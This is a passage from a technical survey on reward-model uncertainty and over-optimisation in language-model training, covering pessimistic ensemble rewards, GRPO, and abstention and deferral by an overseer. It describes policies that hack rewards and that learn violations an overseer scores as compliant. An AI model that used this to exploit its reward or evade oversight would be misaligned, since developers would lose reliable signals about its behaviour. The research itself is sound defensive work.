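If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, $q$ is 0.5. With 16 answers, $m_N$ is about 1.77, so the winner scores 2.5 points above average, but only half of that lead comes from higher quality.

The problem is worse when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose quality has the same spread as before, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar answers and 2 for unfamiliar ones. If an answer scores 3 points above the mean, its expected quality is 2.4 points above the mean if it is familiar, but only 0.6 if it is unfamiliar. About 9% of unfamiliar answers score at least that high, compared with 0.4% of familiar ones, so a search for high scores mostly finds unfamiliar answers with large errors.

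Training runs the same search gradually. *Over-optimisation* begins when the policy's scores keep rising but the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from that point, then declined.

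Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted drift, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range of $K$ by only about 2.3. A law of this form fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99.

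A reward model's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how well it picks the best option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is almost perfectly accurate on past data, yet the option it rates highest is worth nothing. The model's error is in a small region that past data rarely covered, and the highest-rated option comes from that region. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that policies trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way when they drift far enough.

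### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Most pessimistic methods measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn its members' scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{variance rule} = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

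Taking the mean cancels some of the members' independent errors but ignores their disagreement. Suppose five members all give a sound answer 1, and give a bad answer 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6. The means are 1 and 1.2, so the policy learns to prefer the bad answer because of one member's mistake. The minimum and the variance rule both score the sound answer higher. The minimum gives 1 and 0, and the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 1 and 0.62, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 5.76.

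In principle, an average over possible rewards would be safe if it included every possibility with the right probability. The figures of 2.4 and 0.6 above are such averages, and they already allow for the greater error in unfamiliar scores. Five reward models trained on the same data represent far too few of the possibilities, so their average is just another estimate, with errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

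Rewards learned from comparisons have arbitrary offsets, which can distort both the minimum and the variance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) deal with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two rewards towards zero.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They describe the uncertain reward by a distribution $p(r)$, which for an ensemble gives each member's score an equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the answer look as bad as possible, but who pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

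$$\tilde{r} = \min_Q \left\{ E_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

The solution takes four steps:

1. Let $Z = E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, and define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$. This distribution moves probability from high rewards to low ones.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = -\beta \log \frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)} - \beta \log Z$.
3. Substituting this for $r$ makes the terms in $p$ cancel, which leaves a total of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z$.
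4. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if $Q = Q^*$, so the lowest total is $-\beta \log Z$.

The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log E_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is large, the adversary can't afford to change much. If $\mu$ is the mean of $p$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the formula expands to

$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots$$

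where the remaining terms shrink even faster as $\beta$ grows, so the reward tends to the mean. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the remaining terms are all zero, and the variance rule is exact with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

When $\beta$ is small, $\tilde{r}$ is close to the lowest score. Let $m$ be the minimum of the $k$ scores. The average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{-m/\beta}$ and at least $1/k$ of that, so $\tilde{r}$ lies between $m$ and $m + \beta \log k$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does $\beta \log k$, and $\tilde{r}$ approaches $m$.

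Reversing both signs gives $\beta \log E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which Hahami and colleagues derive by averaging over the uncertain reward in a Bayesian account of the same training problem. This value is never below the mean reward, so it gives the policy extra reward for uncertain answers, which is worse than using the mean with no protection.

### Eight members in favour, two against

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives

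$$-\log\left(0.8\,e^{-1} + 0.2\,e^{1}\right) = -\log 0.838 = 0.18$$

The variance rule gives 0.6 − 0.64/2, or 0.28. The two low scores start with 20% of the probability, and the last column of the table shows how much the adversary puts on them.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance rule | Probability on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | 93% |
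| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 | over 99.9% |

For moderate values of $\beta$, the variance rule is too lenient here because it ignores the lopsided shape of the scores. Once $\beta$ drops below 0.2, it returns a reward lower than −1, the worst score any member gave. No weighting of the ten scores could produce −2.6. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they compute the variance, which makes it 0.71 and the last figure −2.96.)

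They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

Choosing $\beta$ is harder than the formula suggests. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty that limits the policy's drift, mainly for simplicity, but note that the two could differ. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives a $\lambda$ of 50, but they used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in the runs where they tracked the ensemble's disagreement. The derivation explains how the rules are related but includes no experiments, and a developer would still have to tune the penalty's strength.

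### The first experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models, differing only in random initialization and data order, to score answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat a single reward model. They raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually over-optimised, while the minimum and the variance rule didn't.

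Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final performance suffered.

When trained on the ensemble's mean score with noisy labels, the policy moved towards answers on which the ensemble's members disagreed, and the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times. With the variance rule, it grew by about 20%.

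Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But on two of the three tasks, when reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave their top score to different answers more than half the time.

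Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. When the largest of these reward models picked summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy this often:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Here the members' diversity mattered more than pessimism. Averaging the members' scores usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum was generally worse, although pessimistic rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summaries. The evaluator in this table was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their mistakes. A separate language-model judge also scored ensembles higher, but its scores showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

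The two results are compatible. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which can affect each model in the ensemble differently. Human preference data also contains consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every model learns those.

### Pessimism before the group average

In GRPO, shrinking an uncertain answer's advantage leaves its score in the group average. That was the weakness in Pan and colleagues' example, where a repetitive answer's score of 20 raises the group average to 9, so a good answer that scores 8 falls below average.

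A pessimistic reward lowers the score before GRPO takes the average. Suppose, as before, that the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 10 for the repetitive answer and 1 for the other three. The table shows what happens if the developer subtracts one or two standard deviations from every score.

| Subtracted | Group average | Repetitive answer, relative to average | Good answer, relative to average |
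|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | +11 | −1 |
| One standard deviation | 5.75 | +4.25 | +1.25 |
| Two standard deviations | 2.5 | −2.5 | +3.5 |

Even the smaller deduction makes the good answer's advantage positive. The larger deduction also makes the policy less likely to give the repetitive answer. Shrinking that answer's positive advantage cannot do this, because the advantage stays positive.

In Pan and colleagues' reward model, confidence was a good guide to which scores to trust. On the half of PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) where each method was most confident, the model's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best rival. Its advantage was much smaller on the other two datasets (0.387 against 0.396, and 0.383 against 0.403). Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy with the model.

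*STAR-GRPO* (2026) did train policies. It scores each answer in two ways and uses both scores to estimate how reliable the reward is before GRPO normalises it. An unreliable score then has less influence on both the group's baseline and the update. The paper tests this in two settings where policies exploit the reward. In one, the policy exploits how the deployed scorer receives its tokens. There, the method stopped the runaway growth of the deployed scorer's reward, while the reward from a standardised reading of the answers improved.

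### Discounting rewards in a simulated world

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by its uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimate from an ensemble, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within the ensemble, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. In the main test, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that give a misleading reward.

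An agent using a standard learning method visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and an agent using the discounted version visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. But the discounted agent's average reward was only 1.23, compared with about 166 for the standard agent. The standard agent's reward came mostly from the traps, so it doesn't measure success. Still, reaching the goal once earns a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the discounted agent often failed to get there, and avoiding traps is much easier for an agent that achieves little else. The size of the reduction is also in doubt, because another table in the paper lists 10 trap visits for the discounted agent on a grid of the same size.

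Division can also raise a reward model's negative scores. If $\mu$ is −2 and the denominator is 2, the result is −1, so uncertainty makes a bad answer look better. Singha proves that the score behaves as intended for positive estimates only. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores would make them positive, but it would also change the size of every discount. An answer with a reward of 2 loses 1 point when divided by 2, but 3.5 points if the developer first adds 5. Subtracting a penalty avoids both problems.

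### No best measure of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the two methods that needed the most compute ran only on models with up to 4 billion. A verdict counted as confident if the ranges for the two answers' rewards didn't overlap. The main score rose with confident correct verdicts and fell with confident wrong ones.

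No method in *RewardUQ* performed best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than the base model's size and earlier training. Methods that add a small component to a frozen model did much better if that model had already been trained as a reward model, while methods that also adjust the model's inner layers depended less on the starting point. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence. A developer may therefore gain more from a better base model than from a more elaborate measure of uncertainty. But *RewardUQ* doesn't test any of the methods in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy to exploit their weaknesses.

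A developer who has a range for each reward can also be pessimistic without training the policy. Liu and colleagues choose the answer with the highest lower bound. If one answer's reward is between 0.3 and 2.7 and another's is between 0.9 and 1.5, they pick the second, even though the first has the higher midpoint. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves the shortfall. They also report better results than ordinary best-of-N sampling in various settings.

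### Mistakes that every member makes

Pessimism based on disagreement can't correct an error that all the members share. If all five members give an empty but well-formatted answer a score of 2, the mean and minimum are both 2, the variance is zero, and the unifying formula returns 2 for every value of $\beta$.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in a list format, compared with roughly 50% of answers after training with an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls but badly for answers far from the training data, and training can push a policy towards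 those distant answers.

Adding members with a shared bias makes an ensemble look much more precise but barely reduces the bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble leads to the right policy if its members are right on average, but to the policy that best satisfies the biased reward if they share a bias. The formula for effective votes applies here too. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges, although averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of one judge's.

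Developers can respond by making the ensemble members more different, and pretraining them separately clearly helped in the experiments. But this takes a lot of compute and didn't prevent the list format or the long summaries. A measure of distance from the training data, such as the $u$ that Xu and colleagues use to choose cases for a stronger judge, can flag an unfamiliar answer even if every member scores it highly. A KL penalty also limits drift whether or not the members agree, which may be why it worked so well combined with pessimism.

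### Uncertain scores that are right

A reward model can be unsure about a score that is correct, and subtracting a penalty then makes the reward less accurate. Pessimism helps only if the reward model overestimates uncertain answers more than it overestimates others. If every answer to a prompt is equally uncertain, GRPO cancels the penalty when it subtracts the group average.

The best correction also depends on whether a score is high or low. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar answer that scores 3 points below average is really only 0.6 points worse than average, because most of its low score is error too. An accurate correction would raise its reward, but a pessimistic rule lowers it further. This rarely matters in best-of-n sampling, where low-scoring answers would not be chosen anyway. In reinforcement learning, the extra penalty pushes the policy harder away from answers that may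 be nearly average.

The defence of the penalty is that training makes overestimated answers more common and underestimated ones rarer. Developers can check whether this justifies a penalty by labelling a few hundred of the policy's high-scoring answers and comparing the size of the overestimate for certain and uncertain ones. They should repeat the check if they rescale the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which makes the same $\lambda$ twice as strict.

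### Good answers that look unfamiliar

A policy can improve by finding answers unlike any in the training data, but pessimism discourages this. Suppose a familiar answer has a mean reward of 1.0 and a variance of 0.1, and a new kind of answer has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.0. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the variance gives rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, so training favours the familiar answer. Even if the new kind is better, the policy gradually stops writing it, and the reward model never gets the examples it would need to learn this.

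Collecting labels for uncertain answers breaks this cycle. If new labels leave the mean at 1.5 and reduce the variance to 0.2, the pessimistic reward rises to 1.3 and training favours the better answer. *RewardUQ* notes that other researchers use the same uncertainty estimates in the opposite way, as a bonus for exploring uncertain answers. A developer can do both by seeking out uncertain answers when gathering labels and penalising them when updating the policy.

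Without new labels, the right amount of pessimism depends on the stakes. If the policy already writes good answers and exploiting the reward model could do serious damage, it is reasonable to accept missing some improvements. A policy that is still poor has more to gain from unfamiliar answers. Using the ensemble's minimum score is the riskiest choice for such a policy, because a low score from one member can be enough to rule out a new kind of answer.

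### Why ambiguity calls for a different response

Pessimism is the wrong response if a case is merely ambiguous. Suppose 60% of people like a joke and rate it 1, while the other 40% dislike it and rate it −1. The average is 0.2, and a reward model trained on many similar jokes can estimate this precisely. If the developer applies the unifying formula to the people's ratings with $\beta = 1$, the reward falls to −0.27. A bland reply that everyone rates 0 now scores higher, even though the joke has the better average. A policy trained this way would learn to avoid humour, politics and anything else people disagree about, and more data would not reduce the penalty.

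To avoid this, a developer has to separate two sources of variance. Suppose each ensemble member $i$ predicts an average rating $\mu_i$ and a spread of human opinion $\sigma_i^2$. The total variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_i(\mu_i) + E_i[\sigma_i^2]$$

The first term measures how much the members' predicted averages differ, and it shrinks with more training data. The second measures how much people disagree. If all the members predict an average of 0.2 for the joke, the first term is zero, and a rule that penalises only that term leaves the reward at 0.2.

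Some of the 2026 methods don't make this distinction. Singha's formula deliberately lowers the reward when annotators disagree, and Pan and colleagues' ranges cover the spread of the ratings themselves. Both can therefore treat a familiar but divisive answer as unreliable.

More context or a clearer rule can settle some ambiguous cases. For the rest, the average rating is a sensible reward. A developer may want to lower the reward for answers that a minority finds seriously harmful, but that is a decision about whose objections count. It belongs in the rule or in a separate penalty, where others can see and dispute it.

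## The same thousand cases under each treatment

This invented example compares the treatments on one set of cases. A calibrated overseer scores 1,000 outputs for a violation, using only five score values. The last column shows the errors that a plain cutoff makes if it flags every output scored 0.5 or more.

| Score | Outputs | Violations | Compliant | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 588 | 12 |
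| 0.20 | 150 | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 230 | 770 | 104 |

The 300 outputs scored 0.20, 0.50 or 0.80 form the uncertain band. They account for 90 of the 104 errors.

### Errors with a cutoff, abstention and deferral

The plain cutoff misses 42 violations and wrongly flags 62 compliant outputs. If it passed the outputs scored exactly 0.50 instead of flagging them, it would still make 104 errors, but J would fall from 0.74 to 0.58. Violations are rarer than compliant outputs, so 50 more misses raise the miss rate by more than 50 fewer false positives lower the false positive rate.

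Abstaining on the whole band avoids 90 errors but leaves 300 outputs without a verdict. The other 700 verdicts include 14 errors, an error rate of 2%. Of the 230 violations, 120 get no verdict, and the overseer misses 12 of the remaining 110. If a missing verdict is between 0.2 and 0.5 times as bad as an error, then under Chow's rule the overseer should abstain only on the 100 outputs scored 0.50, which leaves 54 errors in 900 verdicts.

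Deferral gives the 300 outputs to a second judge. The table assumes that this judge is equally accurate at every score.

| Score | Deferred outputs | Overseer's errors | Errors by a judge who is 85% right | Errors by a judge who is 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 150 | 30 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| All three | 300 | 90 | 45 | 90 |

Including the 14 errors outside the band, deferring the whole band to the better judge reduces the total to 59 errors. The weaker judge leaves it at 104, because the overseer is also right on 70% of the band, so the gain condition isn't met. The weaker judge does help if the developer defers only the outputs scored 0.50, which reduces the total to 84. With the better judge, reviewing those 100 outputs avoids 35 errors, while reviewing the other 200 in the band avoids only 10. These gains assume that people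 don't simply disagree about the outputs scored 0.50.

### The gap in penalties and their spread

A training penalty can take any size, so error counts don't fully describe its effect. One useful measure is the *gap*, the average penalty for violations minus the average penalty for compliant outputs. When every penalty is either 0 or 1, the gap equals J. Dividing the gap by the *spread*, the standard deviation of all 1,000 penalties, shows how large the gap is relative to the total variation.

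| Treatment | Average penalty, violations | Average penalty, compliant | Gap | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 1.70 |
| No penalty in the band | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Full penalty in the band | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| Band left out of the update | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| One-way update in the band | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 1.74 |
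| Ramp starting at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 1.78 |
| Linear penalty | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Band deferred, judge 85% right | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 1.98 |

Giving abstentions no penalty has the same effect as a plain pipeline with its cutoff just above 0.80, and giving them the full penalty has the same effect as a cutoff at 0.20. Both are worse here than the forced verdict at 0.5. This comparison leaves out the larger problem with giving no penalty, which is that the policy might learn how to avoid a verdict.

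Leaving the band out of the update is equivalent to giving its outputs the average penalty of the other 700, about 0.14. The one-way update starts from the forced verdicts but doesn't let an output in the band become more probable through its own reward. It therefore changes the penalty only for the 150 outputs scored 0.20, raising it from zero to the batch average of 0.25, which happens to be close to their true violation rate.

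A pessimistic reward has no row because this overseer returns only a probability, with no measure of how unsure it is of that number.

### Why the linear penalty has the highest ratio

Medical statisticians use the same gap to judge risk models. *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression* (2021) calls it the *discrimination slope* when the scores are predicted probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, the gap depends only on their mean and standard deviation, as *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) shows:

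$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(p)^2}{v(1-v)}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $v$ is the share of violations, which equals the mean score. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.326 and $v$ is 0.23, so the gap is 0.106 / 0.177, or 0.60.

The same approach gives the best possible ratio. Let $f(p)$ be any penalty that depends only on the score, and let $Y$ be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

1. For any penalty, the gap equals $\mathrm{Cov}(f, Y) / (v(1-v))$.
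2. Among outputs with the same score $p$, a share $p$ are violations, because the overseer is calibrated. Replacing $Y$ with $p$ therefore leaves the covariance unchanged, so $\mathrm{Cov}(f, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(f, p)$.
3. Dividing by the spread of the penalties turns the covariance into a correlation:

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\mathrm{SD}(f)} = \mathrm{Corr}(f, p) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{SD}(p)}{v(1-v)}$$

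The last factor is 1.84 for every rule. A correlation can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the penalty rises in a straight line with the probability. The correlation with the probability is 0.92 for the forced verdict, 0.79 for the full penalty in the band and 0.77 for no penalty there. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) shows more generally that the best prediction from some information also has the highest correlation with the outcome.

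Deferral can exceed 1.84 because the second judge adds information that isn't in the score.

### When a forced verdict pushes harder

The linear penalty has a better ratio than the forced verdict but a smaller gap, 0.60 against 0.74. Rounding 0.80 up to 1 and 0.20 down to 0 exaggerates the differences between outputs, usually in the right direction. If the training method doesn't rescale rewards, the forced verdict pushes the policy away from violations about 23% harder than the linear penalty does.

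Whether this matters depends on the method. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that Dr. GRPO and an older method called RLOO both subtract an average and do nothing else, so their advantages differ only by a constant factor. In both, the gap sets the strength of the push. In GRPO with yes-or-no rewards, the push depends on J divided by the spread (1.70 in the table), as in the equation from Rad and colleagues.

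A developer can make up for the linear penalty's smaller gap by multiplying the penalty by 1.23. The scaled penalty has the same gap as the forced verdict and a spread of 0.40 instead of 0.43, so the forced verdict needs roughly 17% more outputs to give an equally precise update. But a developer who replaces verdicts with probabilities and changes nothing else may see slower learning. In a related result, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that true reward rises slowly if a reward model's rewards vary little across the initial policy's answers, however accurately the model ranks them.

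### Small groups can magnify small differences

The ratios above use one spread for all 1,000 outputs, but GRPO computes a separate spread for each prompt. Suppose a group has seven outputs scored 0.02 and one scored 0.20. With the linear penalty, the eighth output gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if its score were 0.98, even though it has an 80% chance of being compliant. Under the forced verdict, all eight outputs pass, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

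*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training models to recommend products, gives limits for this effect. In groups of eight with 0/1 rewards, dividing by the spread of the rewards stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. When rewards are averaged over 40 people's choices, the division can magnify one person's choice 40-fold. The 40-fold figure is a worst case: one run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the method also controlled the length of its answers.

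Two other papers found that graded rewards worked better without the division. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), rewards rose faster and peaked higher. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division gave better and more varied answers with a noisy reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Dividing by the spread of a whole batch is a compromise that keeps most of the linear penalty's advantage without magnifying tiny differences within a group.

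### Yes-or-no and probability rewards from the same judge

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* is a fairly direct test, because it used the same judges for both kinds of reward and divided the rewards by their spread in each batch. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two judges and three training methods. The table shows accuracy on college-level questions from many subjects.

| Training method | Judge | Yes-or-no reward | Probability reward |
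|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B model | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE | 7B model | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B model | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B model | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 72B model | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| RLOO | 7B model | 28.1% | 30.0% |

The probability reward did better in four of the six comparisons, averaging 30.0% against 28.3%. On maths questions, the two rewards were never more than 0.8 points apart. The paper suggests that the judge was nearly certain about most maths answers, which would make the two rewards almost the same. That fits the example, where the treatments differ mainly in the band. But the probability reward's advantage depended on the training method, so the linear penalty's better ratio doesn't guarantee a better policy.

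*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge and three of the eight with the weaker one. Ratings also produced fewer tied rewards, although they weren't consistently more accurate as judgments. A rating can express partial credit as well as doubt, so this result is weaker evidence for hedging.

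### Weighting a verdict gives the same signal

Down-weighting can be equivalent to the linear penalty. Suppose the overseer labels an output +1 if $p$ is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise, and the developer multiplies the label by $|2p-1|$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. If $p$ is at least 0.5, the result is $2p-1$. If $p$ is below 0.5, the result is $-1 \times (1-2p)$, which is also $2p-1$.

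| Score | Label | Weight | Product | $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 | 0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.50 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +1 | 0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.98 | +1 | 0.96 | +0.96 | +0.96 |

This is the linear penalty doubled and shifted down by 1. Subtracting the average removes the shift, and halving the learning rate or dividing by the spread can cancel the doubling. The ratio is again 1.84.

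The equivalence holds only if the developer applies the weight before subtracting the average. In this batch, the average of $2p-1$ is −0.54, so an output scored 0.50 has an above-average penalty and becomes less probable even though its weight is zero. If the developer multiplies the advantage by the weight instead, that output has no effect. The ratio then falls to 1.79, and the gap falls to 0.55 on the scale of the earlier table.

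Such weights have some theoretical support in ordinary classification. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) weights each case's loss by its margin, a measure of how far its label is from a coin flip, and proves a tighter limit on the error where the margin is large. This result applies to clear cases and doesn't show that the classifier gets better at doubtful ones.

### An overconfident overseer

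Now suppose the overseer is overconfident but the outputs are the same. In a mild version, its log-odds double, so 0.20 becomes 0.06, 0.80 becomes 0.94, and 0.50 doesn't change. In a severe version, every score below 0.5 becomes 0.02 and every other score becomes 0.98. The developer still treats scores between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain.

| Treatment | Calibrated | Mildly overconfident | Severely overconfident |
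|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention: errors and verdicts | 14 in 700 | 54 in 900 | 104 in 1,000 |
| Linear penalty: gap and ratio | 0.60 and 1.84 | 0.65 and 1.82 | 0.71 and 1.70 |

Mild overconfidence barely affects the linear penalty, because the scores keep their order and the penalties stay close to a straight line. It harms abstention much more, because 200 doubtful outputs leave the band. A developer who trusted the new scores would expect about 12 errors among the 900 verdicts, when there are actually 54. Severe overconfidence empties the band, so abstention and deferral have no effect. The linear penalty then has the same ratio as a forced verdict.

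Real judges can come close to the severe version. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave most of their verdicts a confidence of 90% to 100%, but their accuracy was much lower. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 to 47 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

Halving the log-odds would repair the mild version exactly. This is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds by one number chosen on labelled cases. Those cases should come from the task where the correction will be used. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task had a "harm rate" of 9%, compared with 34% for a correction fitted on a different task. No such correction can repair the severe version, because outputs that were once scored 0.50 and 0.98 now have the same score.

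### When the policy changes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that reward models' scores drift as the policy improves. A correction fitted before training can therefore go out of date, just as a cutoff can.

Suppose the policy in the original example learns to replace 60 compliant outputs with violations that the overseer scores 0.02. The scores look the same as before, but abstention now leaves 74 errors in 700 verdicts, and deferral to the better judge leaves 119 errors in all. The ratio falls to 1.30 for the forced verdict and 1.40 for the linear penalty. None of the treatments adjusts for the new violations, because they are all outside the band.

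Such a change may not show up in the training reward either. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that used the policy's majority answers as labels. Its reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward. Checking for most of the warning signs below requires a labelled sample of these outputs, including ones with confident scores.

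| Treatment | What it needs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | A sensible cutoff and a J above zero on the policy's outputs | Training reward rises while accuracy on labelled outputs stalls or falls |
| Abstention | Scores that single out likely errors, and a rule for unjudged outputs | The share of unjudged outputs grows, or labelled outputs show more errors among the verdicts |
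| Deferral | A second judge who is better on the deferred cases and has time for them | The second judge does no better than the first on those cases, or a backlog builds up |
| Down-weighting | Lower average weights on wrong verdicts than on right ones | Errors make up more of the total weight than of the verdicts, or the policy stops improving on hard and rare cases |
| Partial update | Knowledge of which passages or verdicts are reliable, or a removable part that absorbs the unwanted behaviour | The behaviour survives removal of that part, or one-way training produces garbled or repetitive text |
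| Hedged penalty | Roughly calibrated probabilities, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from a violation | Suspicion scores fall but violations don't, or violations become more common despite the penalty |
| Pessimistic reward | A measure of uncertainty that is higher where the reward model overestimates | Ensemble members agree on high scores for bad answers, or the policy stops trying good but unfamiliar ones |
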